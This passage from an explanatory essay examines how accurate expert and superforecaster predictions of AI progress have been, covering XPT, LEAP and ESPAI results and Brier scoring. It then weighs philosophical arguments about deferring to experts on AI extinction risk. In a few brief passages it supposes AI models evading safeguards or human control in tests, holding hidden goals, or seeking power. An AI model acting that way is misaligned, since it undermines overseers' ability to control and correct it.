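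A larger sample would improve the Cybernews poll but not the Harvard one. Surveying 10,000 randomly chosen authors would shrink the Cybernews poll's margin of error to about one point. The Harvard respondents had all chosen to attend a lecture about human extinction, and the median answer from 10,000 such people would probably still be far above that of AI researchers.

### A checklist for reading a survey

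- Find the exact question. Note the outcome, the deadline and any assumption, such as that AI companies proceed unimpeded.
- Check whether respondents entered a number or chose from a list. If the lowest option is "under 5%", the survey cannot distinguish 4% from one in a million.
- Look for other wordings of the same question. If they give 5% and 10%, treat both as rough readings of the same opinion.
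- Find out how the organisers chose people and whether the invitation revealed the subject.
- Look up how many people answered the particular question, not just how many took the survey, and how many received an invitation.
- Imagine that a tenth of the non-respondents hold the opposite view, and check whether the headline would survive.
- Use the date when people answered, not the date of publication. For ESPAI 2024 these are 21 months apart.
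- Before accepting that opinion has changed, make sure that both surveys put the same question to similar people.

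## How accurate have expert forecasts about AI been?

Good wording and sampling help a survey record what experts believe, but only later events can show whether the experts are right. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years checking political experts' forecasts against what happened. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, traces his interest to the 1980s, when highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going and what would happen next.

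### Tetlock's study of political experts

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. Together they gave more than 80,000 probabilities. A typical question described three possible futures, such as more, less, or about the same political freedom in a country, and the expert divided 100% among them. Tetlock then waited to see which one happened.

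The average expert did little better than chance. Simple statistical rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue, beat the experts. Specialists were no more accurate in their own field than experts from other fields.

The experts did beat undergraduates who had read only short briefings, so their knowledge was worth something. People who combined many ideas and readily changed their minds forecast better than people who explained everything with one theory. The questions were about politics and economics, so the results may not hold for machine-learning researchers. But they are a good reason to ask for an expert's track record as well as their credentials.

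### How to score a forecast

A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Some researchers add the squared errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles every score, so scores from different studies may not be comparable.

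The Brier score measures both calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, and discrimination, which is the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Another forecaster says 90% on half of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. She is just as well calibrated, but her score is better, at 0.09 instead of 0.25.

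We can learn little from scoring forecasts of extinction. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score them. If humanity is still alive in 2100, someone who gave extinction a 10% chance scores 0.01 on that question, and someone who gave it a 0.1% chance scores 0.000001. Both scores look excellent, and we can't tell from a single question which person was better calibrated.

Tetlock and his colleagues first identified superforecasters in later tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters judged events 60 days away. Combining forecasts also improves accuracy. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives scores of 0.146 for the combined forecasts of superforecasters and 0.195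 for those of regular forecasters. But it cautions that tournament organisers choose specific questions with deadlines and clear outcomes, and that real decisions rarely involve questions this well defined.

### The check of XPT's short-run forecasts

XPT, the 2022 tournament on existential risk, included short-run questions so the organisers could test participants' accuracy. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

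| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The same advances in language models led to all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures about a 1 in 500 chance.

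Participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Participants also expected machines to capture at least thirty times more carbon dioxide from the air than the machines did.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score matched the 3rd percentile of participants. Yet individual participants, much like Tetlock's experts, failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and continuing the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of all participants' forecasts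 was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no better than continuing the trend.

The organisers also found no consistent relationship between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks, including extinction. The correlations were all close to zero.

The superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did, which is a reason to give somewhat less weight to their much lower probability of AI-caused extinction (0.38% against 3%). It is not a reason to replace their figure with the experts', because the table has only four results on AI progress and they are closely related. The lack of correlation also counts against inferring that the superforecasters underestimated the risk of extinction. However, the institute measured accuracy over all 38 questions, including those on hydrogen and nuclear weapons, and accuracy on AI questions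 might be a better guide to judgment about AI.

### Other forecasts of AI progress

Several other forecasts made before ChatGPT were also too cautious. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional superforecasters underestimated progress on two difficult benchmarks. Forecasters underestimated progress again in his follow-up contest for 2023. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, AI experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters, the reverse of what happened in XPT. ESPAI respondents in mid-2022 thought AI was years away from being able to write a high-school history essay, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

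Forecasters have also erred in the other direction. In 2019 the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting platform Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyses the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. It reports that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of relevant publications.

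More recent forecasts of benchmark scores have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* assesses the forecasts of 421 people who answered an AI Digest survey. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
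| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

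These forecasters were far from typical, since the organisers recruited them mainly through social media and a newsletter, and half expected machines to do every task better than humans by 2030. Even so, they greatly underestimated how fast revenue would grow. They also expected more public concern than there was, which suggests that people who follow AI closely can overestimate how much others notice it. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so the good benchmark forecasts don't confirm the early dates.

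Benchmark scores are also an imperfect measure of progress. Sarma and colleagues point out that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years, and that test questions can leak into training data. A forecaster can therefore predict a score correctly and still misjudge how useful the system will be.

### LEAP forecasts that events have overtaken

LEAP should eventually provide a better record. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's purpose as collecting precise, falsifiable forecasts to replace the bold claims that dominate public debate. The panel began in 2025, so few of its forecasts have resolved, but events have already overtaken some of them.

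In late 2025, the median LEAP expert predicted that the best AI model in 2026 would solve 14% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a difficult programming test, and that this would rise to 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress in the most advanced AI systems.

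That is a strong conclusion to draw from a small test. A reader of the institute's article pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's 33% amounts to five. The best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three, two fewer than GPT-5.2. The forecast was still clearly too low, but the jump from one problem to five exaggerates how far AI advanced. The institute's conclusion is more convincing alongside the XPT results, which it also cites.

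LEAP's forecasts of how long a task AI can complete have held up somewhat better. The research organisation METR measures how long the software tasks that a model completes with 80% success would take a human. In a survey that began in April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The public's forecast was already too low, and the experts' would be too low if any model exceeded that result by 20 minutes before the end of the year. The median expert did not expect a result of eight hours until 2030.

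Superforecasters may even have underestimated AI's progress at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a February 2026 summary of LEAP, a survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters' score on a forecasting test by 2028. Good Judgment disputes the way the institute summarised its findings. De Neufville, who works with a company that sells AI forecasts, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that the institute announced in July that AI had probably drawn level with skilled humans on that test. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to humans and machines, for the first time. The forecast remains open because the July announcement did not say that AI had beaten humans on the test, but 2028 now looks late.

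Forecasters who do well on ordinary questions may not do well on other kinds. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. Estimates of catastrophe under slow or rapid AI progress are also conditional, and humans have no proven record on such questions either.

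### What the shift in ESPAI's dates shows

The date by which ESPAI respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task has moved earlier in each round.

| Round | 50% date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Some publications give 2059 for the 2022 round, because the median answer was 37 years. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites 2061, although later rounds had replaced that figure. The forecast date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, but then it moved by 18 years within two years.

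The 2016 and 2024 dates can't both be good estimates, so researchers must have been wrong at some point, unless the samples differed. The shift doesn't show that 2042 is still too late, because researchers may have corrected their mistake, or overreacted to ChatGPT and settled on too early a date.

A careful forecaster should not expect to revise a probability in a particular direction. Suppose a researcher gives human-level AI by 2040 a 40% chance and thinks next year's news is equally likely to raise this to 60% or lower it to 20%. Those average to 40%, so her present figure is consistent. If she thought the rise had an 80% chance, the average would be 52% (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20%), and she should say 52% now. People who keep revising in the same direction may be reacting too slowly to evidence, and if so, their next revision will probably go the same way. But three shifts, two of them in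 the years around ChatGPT's release, are only weak evidence that forecasters react too slowly.

Different people answered each ESPAI round, so the changes may also partly reflect who took part. LEAP can follow the same people over time. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average rating rose, more so among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that most participants' ratings changed little, but 15% raised their rating by more than one point on the ten-point scale and 11% lowered theirs by that much.

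LEAP's experts also expect human-level AI later than ESPAI's researchers did. In 2026, the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AI outperforms top professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations. If that happens, the median date is 2050, and the date by which the experts give a 75% chance is 2065. Without assuming that it happens, the 50% date falls between those two years, because an overall probability of 50% corresponds to 62.5% under the assumption (0.5 / 0.8). The definitions differ, and questions about occupations tend to produce later dates than questions about tasks, but LEAP's results are still a reason not to treat 2042 as a date on which experts are converging.

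### Forecasts of capability and forecasts of harm

Nearly all the forecasts checked so far concern what AI can do, how much it costs or how much money it makes. Most forecasts of serious harm have deadlines in 2050 or 2100. A few will resolve sooner, such as LEAP's forecast of American cybercrime losses in 2026. More will resolve in 2030, including XPT questions on public health emergencies and nuclear weapons.

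Forecasts of dangerous capabilities fall between the two. The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models during 2025. They put the chance of a rise from low to medium at 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for models' ability to act on their own, and the chance of a rise from medium to high at only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three rises happened. Epoch AI says many forecasters hadn't expected models to give non-experts meaningful help in creating threats of this last kind. It also mentions a study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated such help. A higher rating means only that a model could help someone do harm.

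Someone who underestimates AI progress has not necessarily underestimated the danger. The probability of a catastrophe depends on how likely AI is to reach a given level and how likely a catastrophe is if it does. LEAP's median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. A forecaster who accepts those medians and gives rapid progress a 10% chance should put the overall risk at 2.8%. If she raises the chance of rapid progress to 50% after seeing the latest models, her estimate rises to 6%.

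But she may also learn how dangerous capable systems are. If she had expected models that win mathematics medals to cause disasters, and they did not, she has reason to lower her estimates. Halving both LEAP figures would bring her overall estimate down to 3%, almost where it began. If the models instead evaded their safeguards more often than she expected, she should raise both figures, and her overall estimate would be above 6%.

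LEAP's forecasters made similar arguments in their written explanations. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, both optimists and pessimists thought faster progress raises risk because policy and society have less time to adapt. But some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before one killed a tenth of humanity. We can't tell from a record of benchmark forecasts whether that expectation is right.

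### The case against probabilities of extinction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), they consider three ways to estimate a probability and argue that none works for this risk.

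An inductive estimate comes from counting similar past events, but an AI that could destroy humanity has no close precedent. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low probability of extinction, but that estimate would describe today's technology, not the future systems people fear.

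A deductive estimate comes from a well-tested theory. Astronomers can use physics to calculate the chance that a known asteroid will hit the Earth. No comparable theory predicts how an advanced AI would behave, or how companies and governments would respond to it.

That leaves subjective estimates, which rest on a forecaster's judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can forecast some events well this way, but only where a track record shows it. Forecasters have no such record for rare catastrophes, and skill at predicting next year's election may not carry over to them. The XPT check, published a year after their essay, supports this point. It found that accuracy on short-run questions was not associated with any particular view of extinction risk.

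Narayanan objects to forecasts that nobody can check but that people present to governments as if they were measurements. He does not object to forecasting in general, and he co-wrote the paper that introduced LEAP.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made a related demand in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger had warned of extinction. In a CNN report that Scripps News republished, she said that "scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments." A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would prove it wrong. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, also asked for a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences before governments legislate. He pointed out that blueprints for chemical weapons are already on the internet,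 but that laws and supply-chain controls keep people from building the weapons.

Nate Soares, who considers extinction the most likely outcome, replied in the same report that the exact method doesn't matter, because an AI that could improve itself would find strategies that humans cannot imagine. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who assumes that a danger must be unreal if nobody can describe it in detail. A beginner can predict that a grandmaster will beat him without knowing which moves she will play. But his prediction rests on thousands of earlier games between strong and weak players, and humanity has never competed against a superintelligence. Soares's answer also makes his claim harder to test, because he can suppose that the AI would find a way around any practical obstacle.

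Khlaaf's standard is too strict if it rules out every probability for a single event, since sceptics' low estimates would fail it too. But she can reasonably ask people who give high estimates to name earlier events that would change their minds. They could predict, for example, how often new models will evade human control in tests, or when AI will do research without human help. If those predictions failed, their case for a high risk of extinction would be weaker.

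### Why refusing to guess doesn't help

Katja Grace of AI Impacts replies that every policy already rests on a guess about the risk. Suppose safety audits cost $1 billion a year and prevent one in ten AI catastrophes, each of which costs $10 trillion. The audits are worth their cost if the yearly probability of a catastrophe is above 0.1%, because 0.1% × 10% × $10 trillion = $1 billion. A government that rejects the audits as too expensive is acting as if the probability were below 0.1%, even if no one has estimated it.

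Stating a probability also lets other people criticise it. Molly Hickman of Metaculus, answering Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress accurately. That holds for questions that resolve within a few years, but not yet for extinction. Aryeh Englander raised a different objection in a reader's comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, writing that if the risk is so uncertain, they can't be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary or would make matters worse.

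These replies show that governments need some view of the risk, but not that expert medians supply a good one. Grace herself calls experts' predictions "inconsistent and unreliable". She writes that their answers vary so widely that most individuals must be far from the truth, although the group's combined judgment could still be good. Governments also don't have to express their view as a single number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert judgment may be the best evidence available but recommends additional tools that describe uncertainty without a probability.

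Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would help under a range of risk estimates. The audits in the example qualify because they are worth their cost at any yearly probability above 0.1%. Suppose that a complete halt to AI development would cost $1 trillion a year and remove the risk entirely. The halt would be worthwhile against a $10 trillion catastrophe only if the yearly probability were above 10%. People whose estimates fall between 0.1% and 10% would therefore accept the audits and reject the halt, without needing to agree on a number.

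Extinction would be a much larger loss. If a government valued that loss at $1,000 trillion, the halt would be worthwhile at any yearly probability above 0.1%. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% in ten years is slightly more than 1% a year, which would justify the halt. The estimate of 0.38% over the rest of the century is about 0.005% a year, which would not. Whether to adopt the most drastic policy would then depend on estimates that nobody has been able to check.

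## Why defer to experts at all, and when should an argument count for more?

Nobody has been able to check experts' estimates of extinction risk against events, so why should readers give those estimates more weight than their own judgment of the arguments? The usual answer is that people already depend on experts for most of what they know. Most philosophers accept this, but they disagree about how far people should depend on experts. That disagreement matters most when experts contradict one another, as they do about AI.

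### Relying on what other people know

Few people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have read any of the studies. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists this belief among the many he holds without having the evidence, along with the diagnosis of his irregular heartbeat. He argues that such beliefs are still rational. If a patient has good reason to think that her doctor has good reasons for a diagnosis, she has good reason to believe it, even if she couldn't follow the doctor's reasoning. Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone.

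Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, notes that Hardwig could imagine collecting the evidence for some of these beliefs himself, but lacks the time and ability to do so for all of them. Hardwig concedes that experts' superior knowledge gives them a rational authority that limits a layperson's intellectual independence.

He claims more than he needs to when he says he believes these things without evidence. A thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature even for someone who doesn't know how thermometers work, and a reliable expert's word is evidence in the same sense. If so, deference needs no special rule, and a reader should trust experts about as much as their reliability on that kind of question warrants.

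Michael Huemer's *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005) compares three ways of forming an opinion on a disputed public question: adopting the view of most experts, holding no opinion, and studying the arguments for oneself. Huemer thinks adopting the experts' view is more reliable than studying the arguments, which is what teachers usually recommend. Experts know more about the subject and have spent far longer on it. A layperson who studies the arguments for a week gains little if she ends up agreeing with the experts, and if she disagrees, the mistake is probably hers. Where the experts themselves are divided, his reasoning favours holding no firm opinion, because a week of reading is unlikely to settle a question that years of research have not.

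Huemer's argument works only where experts are more reliable than laypeople. In XPT, experts and superforecasters did far better than educated members of the public on the short-run questions, which supports his argument. But nobody has shown that they have a similar advantage in forecasting extinction. A machine-learning researcher knows much more than a lawyer about training models, but the risk also depends on how governments would respond to early accidents, and the lawyer may know as much about that.

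### Does an expert's belief replace the reader's own reasons?

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that when people recognise someone as an authority, the authority's belief should replace their own reasons, not be added to them. Philosophers call this preemption. Her justification is that people will be right more often if they believe what the authority believes than if they try to work out the answer themselves. Thomas Grundmann defends a similar rule, that people should set aside their own reasoning about a claim once they discover that an authority believes it. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) quotes him on this and objects that this picture fits too easily with the idea of a natural hierarchy of intelligence.

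A numerical example shows why preemption is attractive. Suppose an authority gets 90 of every 100 yes-or-no questions right, a layperson gets 70 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 34 questions, and the authority will be right on 27 of those. The layperson would therefore raise her score from 70 to 90 by always adopting the authority's answer instead of trusting her own.

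Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, thinks an expert is better understood as an adviser, whose word is one piece of evidence among others. She objects that someone who has set her own reasons aside cannot notice when an authority says something outrageous. Defenders of preemption can answer that an outrageous claim is a sign that the speaker was never an authority. But a person can recognise the claim as outrageous only by using the reasons that preemption requires her to set aside.

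The same example also supports Lackey. The authority is right on 63 of 66 questions (95%) when the layperson agrees, but only 79% of the time when she disagrees. She should adopt the authority's answer in both cases, but her own opinion still affects how confident she should be. That makes little difference if she only needs a yes or no, but it matters a great deal for AI risk, where the question is whether to put the probability of harm at 1%, 5% or 20%.

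Preemption also doesn't help when two authorities contradict each other, since a person can't replace her reasons with both of their beliefs. On Lackey's view, a reader can treat each expert's word as evidence and ask for reasons. This view also fits using a survey median as a baseline.

### Goldman's five tests, applied to Hinton and LeCun

Hardwig describes a layperson's trust in experts as at least partly blind. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) argues that it need not be. Goldman identifies five sources of evidence that can help a layperson choose between two rival experts: their arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, the opinions of people qualified to judge their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. All five are hard to use when choosing between Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, whose estimates of the risk of extinction differ by a factor of about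 a thousand.

Hinton argues that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones, and that an AI would find power useful for almost any goal. LeCun replies that the urge to dominate comes from human evolution, not from intelligence, and that engineers can give machines goals that keep them under control. Goldman doesn't expect laypeople to judge such claims directly. He suggests they look for indirect signs, such as whether only one of the experts can answer the other's objections. This test can favour a skilled debater over a better scientist, and it doesn't show whom to believe here, because both men have replies to the obvious objections.

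Counting supporters seems more promising, but only if they were asked about the same outcome over the same period. In September 2026, Hinton called a 10% estimate of extinction within ten years not unreasonable, while LeCun's figure is below 0.01%. In ESPAI 2024, 51% of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, which appears to give Hinton far more support than LeCun. But the survey question includes disempowerment and has no deadline, so a researcher who answered 10% may think that Hinton exaggerates.

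Goldman also warns that followers who agree with a guru add nothing to the guru's own word unless they would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle doesn't hold in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to agree with Coady is that some followers choose their leaders well. If a hospital's nurses all take their children to the same surgeon, that is evidence of the surgeon's skill, even if none of the nurses can operate. We don't know how many AI researchers formed their estimates independently, how many chose a guide carefully, and how many repeated a familiar number.

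Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun have nearly equal credentials. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio, and Hinton also has a Nobel Prize. The awards are excellent evidence that both understand neural networks, but poor evidence that either can predict what a technology that doesn't yet exist will do to humanity.

They differ more in their interests. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. LeCun worked for more than a decade at Meta, which could lose a great deal of money under strict regulation, and then started his own AI company. This gives LeCun a clearer motive to play down the danger, although Hinton may also find it hard to back away from a warning that made headlines around the world. But people with a motive to say something are often right. A motive is a reason to check their claims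 more carefully, so knowing about it is of little use to a layperson who can't check them.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because laypeople can often verify a prediction they could never have made, such as the date of an eclipse. Hinton and LeCun share their greatest success, since both worked on neural networks for decades while most of their colleagues doubted the approach. Both have also been wrong. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within about five years. In 2022 LeCun said that a model trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table moves the object on it, and chatbots were soon answering such questions correctly. The two erred in opposite directions about what AI could do, but neither mistake shows whether an advanced AI would turn against people.

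*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that laypeople have little hope of settling an expert dispute by assessing the issue themselves, but doubts that assessing the experts will reliably lead them to a better-justified judgment. The case of Hinton and LeCun supports that doubt, because Goldman's tests give some reason to reject LeCun's extremely low figure but hardly any to adopt Hinton's. A survey of many researchers is a better starting point, partly because neither man's opinion counts for more than one answer in it.

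### When an argument makes authority irrelevant

Goldman's tests are for people who can't judge the subject themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers what happens when they can. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, he imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. At first it is sensible to believe the geologist. But if both then present equally good technical cases, and their references check out, the geologist's fame should hardly matter any more. Yudkowsky writes this as:

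P(H | argument, authority) = P(H | argument)

H is the claim, and the vertical bar means "given". For someone who already knows the argument, learning which experts accept it does not change the probability that the claim is true.

The equation follows from the assumptions that true claims tend to have good arguments in their favour and that experts who examine those arguments come to accept the claims. An expert's belief is therefore evidence that good arguments exist, but someone who has seen the arguments no longer needs that evidence.

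Yudkowsky illustrates this with a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. While it runs, the pavement is slippery 90% of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of slippery pavement at 9%. If she learns that the sprinkler is on, she should raise this to 90%, whatever the time of day, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

The equation holds only if the reader knows how good the argument is and the argument contains everything that connects the expert's belief to the truth.

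Expert opinion still matters when a reader cannot judge the argument. Someone with no training in mathematics may find a false proof as convincing as a sound one, so even after she reads a proof, mathematicians' acceptance of it remains valuable evidence. Yudkowsky agrees, and writes that to such a reader technical arguments are "just impressive noises".

The other case is an expert with evidence that the argument leaves out. If the pavement in Yudkowsky's example can also freeze at night, the time matters again, even to someone who knows that the sprinkler is on. Similarly, a researcher at an AI company may have watched a model evade its controls in a test the company never published. Her concern is partly evidence about that test, even for a reader who has understood everything she has written. Long experience has the same effect when an expert can't put all of it into words. Yudkowsky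 accepts that a statement about probability deserves slightly more trust if it comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than if it comes from Yudkowsky himself, because Jaynes had fifty more years of experience. But he adds that a strong argument can easily outweigh this advantage, and mentions a minor error he found in one of Jaynes's books by checking the algebra.

Arguments about AI usually contain some steps that a layperson can check and some that she can't. She can see for herself that a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment is not a 10% chance of extinction, so her own judgment should count for more there, even if a Nobel laureate confuses the two. She can't easily check whether current training methods tend to give models hidden goals, so the experts' judgment should count for more on that question. This distinction is hard to apply because people often think they have understood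 a technical argument when they haven't.

### How modest should a reader be?

Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, gives an example of this mistake. A student in an introductory economics course learns that employers may dismiss workers whose labour is worth less than the minimum wage, and thinks this is a decisive argument against a minimum wage. Economists know this argument and are still divided on the issue, so they probably know other things that the student doesn't.

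Gregory Lewis, who researches biological risks, concludes that people should give their own opinion no more weight than that of each other person who is equally well placed to judge. On most subjects, experts are better placed than laypeople and deserve much more weight. He compares a layperson's opinion to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock, whose reading should not be adjusted towards the sundial's by anyone who can see it.

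Lewis's main argument concerns two equally reliable people, Adam and Beatrice, who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. After they discuss all their reasons, Adam thinks there is an 80% chance that it is, and Beatrice 40%. An outsider who knows only these figures has no reason to favour either person, and so should say about 60%. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should say the same, because the right answer can't depend on which of them you are. If Adam moves the joint estimate back towards his own because he still finds the shape of the leaves convincing, he counts the leaves twice, since they are the reason he said 80%.

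He responds similarly to people who distrust experts because experts are biased or have made bad forecasts, asking them, "How are you better?" Even if AI researchers have made poor forecasts, a layperson who has never made any has not shown that hers would be more accurate.

The best reply to Lewis is that people must use their own judgment to decide who the experts are. He discusses a good example from the early 1940s, when specialists in explosives would probably have said that a bomb thousands of times more powerful was impossible, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project knew it was possible. Someone who wanted to defer to experts would have needed to know some physics to see that the physicists were the right ones to ask. AI risk raises the same problem. Deferring to the superforecasters in XPT gives a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100, and deferring to the AI safety leaders surveyed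 in 2026 gives a 25% chance of extinction or disempowerment. To choose between the groups, a reader has to decide whether forecasting skill or specialised study matters more, which is already part of the dispute about AI. Lewis concedes that his method works less well in such cases. When experts disagree and there is no way to tell who is better placed to judge, he recommends having little confidence in any answer.

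A more theoretical objection is that strong modesty defeats itself. Few philosophers who study disagreement accept it, so a modest person ought to defer to them and abandon modesty. Lewis replies that many theories have problems when applied to themselves, and proposes exempting modesty from its own rule, though he admits this is inelegant.

Yudkowsky argues against modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He claims that institutions can make obvious mistakes when the people in charge gain nothing from correcting them, and that outsiders can sometimes recognise these mistakes. In the early 2010s, after reading economists' blogs, he became confident that the Bank of Japan's monetary policy was costing the country trillions of dollars. He reports that economic growth improved after new leaders adopted the policy he favoured.

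Yudkowsky also thinks that modesty makes people throw away what they know about themselves. About a third of humanity is asleep at any moment, and most people who are dreaming don't realise it. If a person could consider only that she seems to be awake, she would have to conclude she has a 33% chance of being asleep. She is right to reject that conclusion because she has much more detailed evidence. For the same reason, he argues, someone who has studied common errors of reasoning and practised avoiding them need not assume she is only as reliable as others who believe they reason well.

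This is a good objection to ignoring all evidence of individual ability, but Lewis doesn't do that. He gives more weight to people who have shown better judgment, for example by becoming superforecasters. A comment on the version of his essay that he posted as Thrasymachus warned readers not to assume that Yudkowsky's book was only about Lewis's strong form of modesty. Lewis and Yudkowsky disagree most about someone with no measured record who finds her own reasoning better than the experts'. Lewis thinks her impression is very weak evidence, because cranks have it too. Yudkowsky thinks she may rely on her reasoning as long as she checks the results.

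The strongest reply to Yudkowsky is that one success doesn't show how often his method fails. People remember the outsider who was right about a central bank and forget the many who were wrong. Lewis writes that even the most admired contrarians he knows are right more often than chance but still wrong more often than not. The Bank of Japan case is also a weak example of a layperson beating the experts, because Yudkowsky sided with some economists against others. Yudkowsky himself warns careless readers in *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of the book, that "you will detect inadequacy every time you go looking for it".

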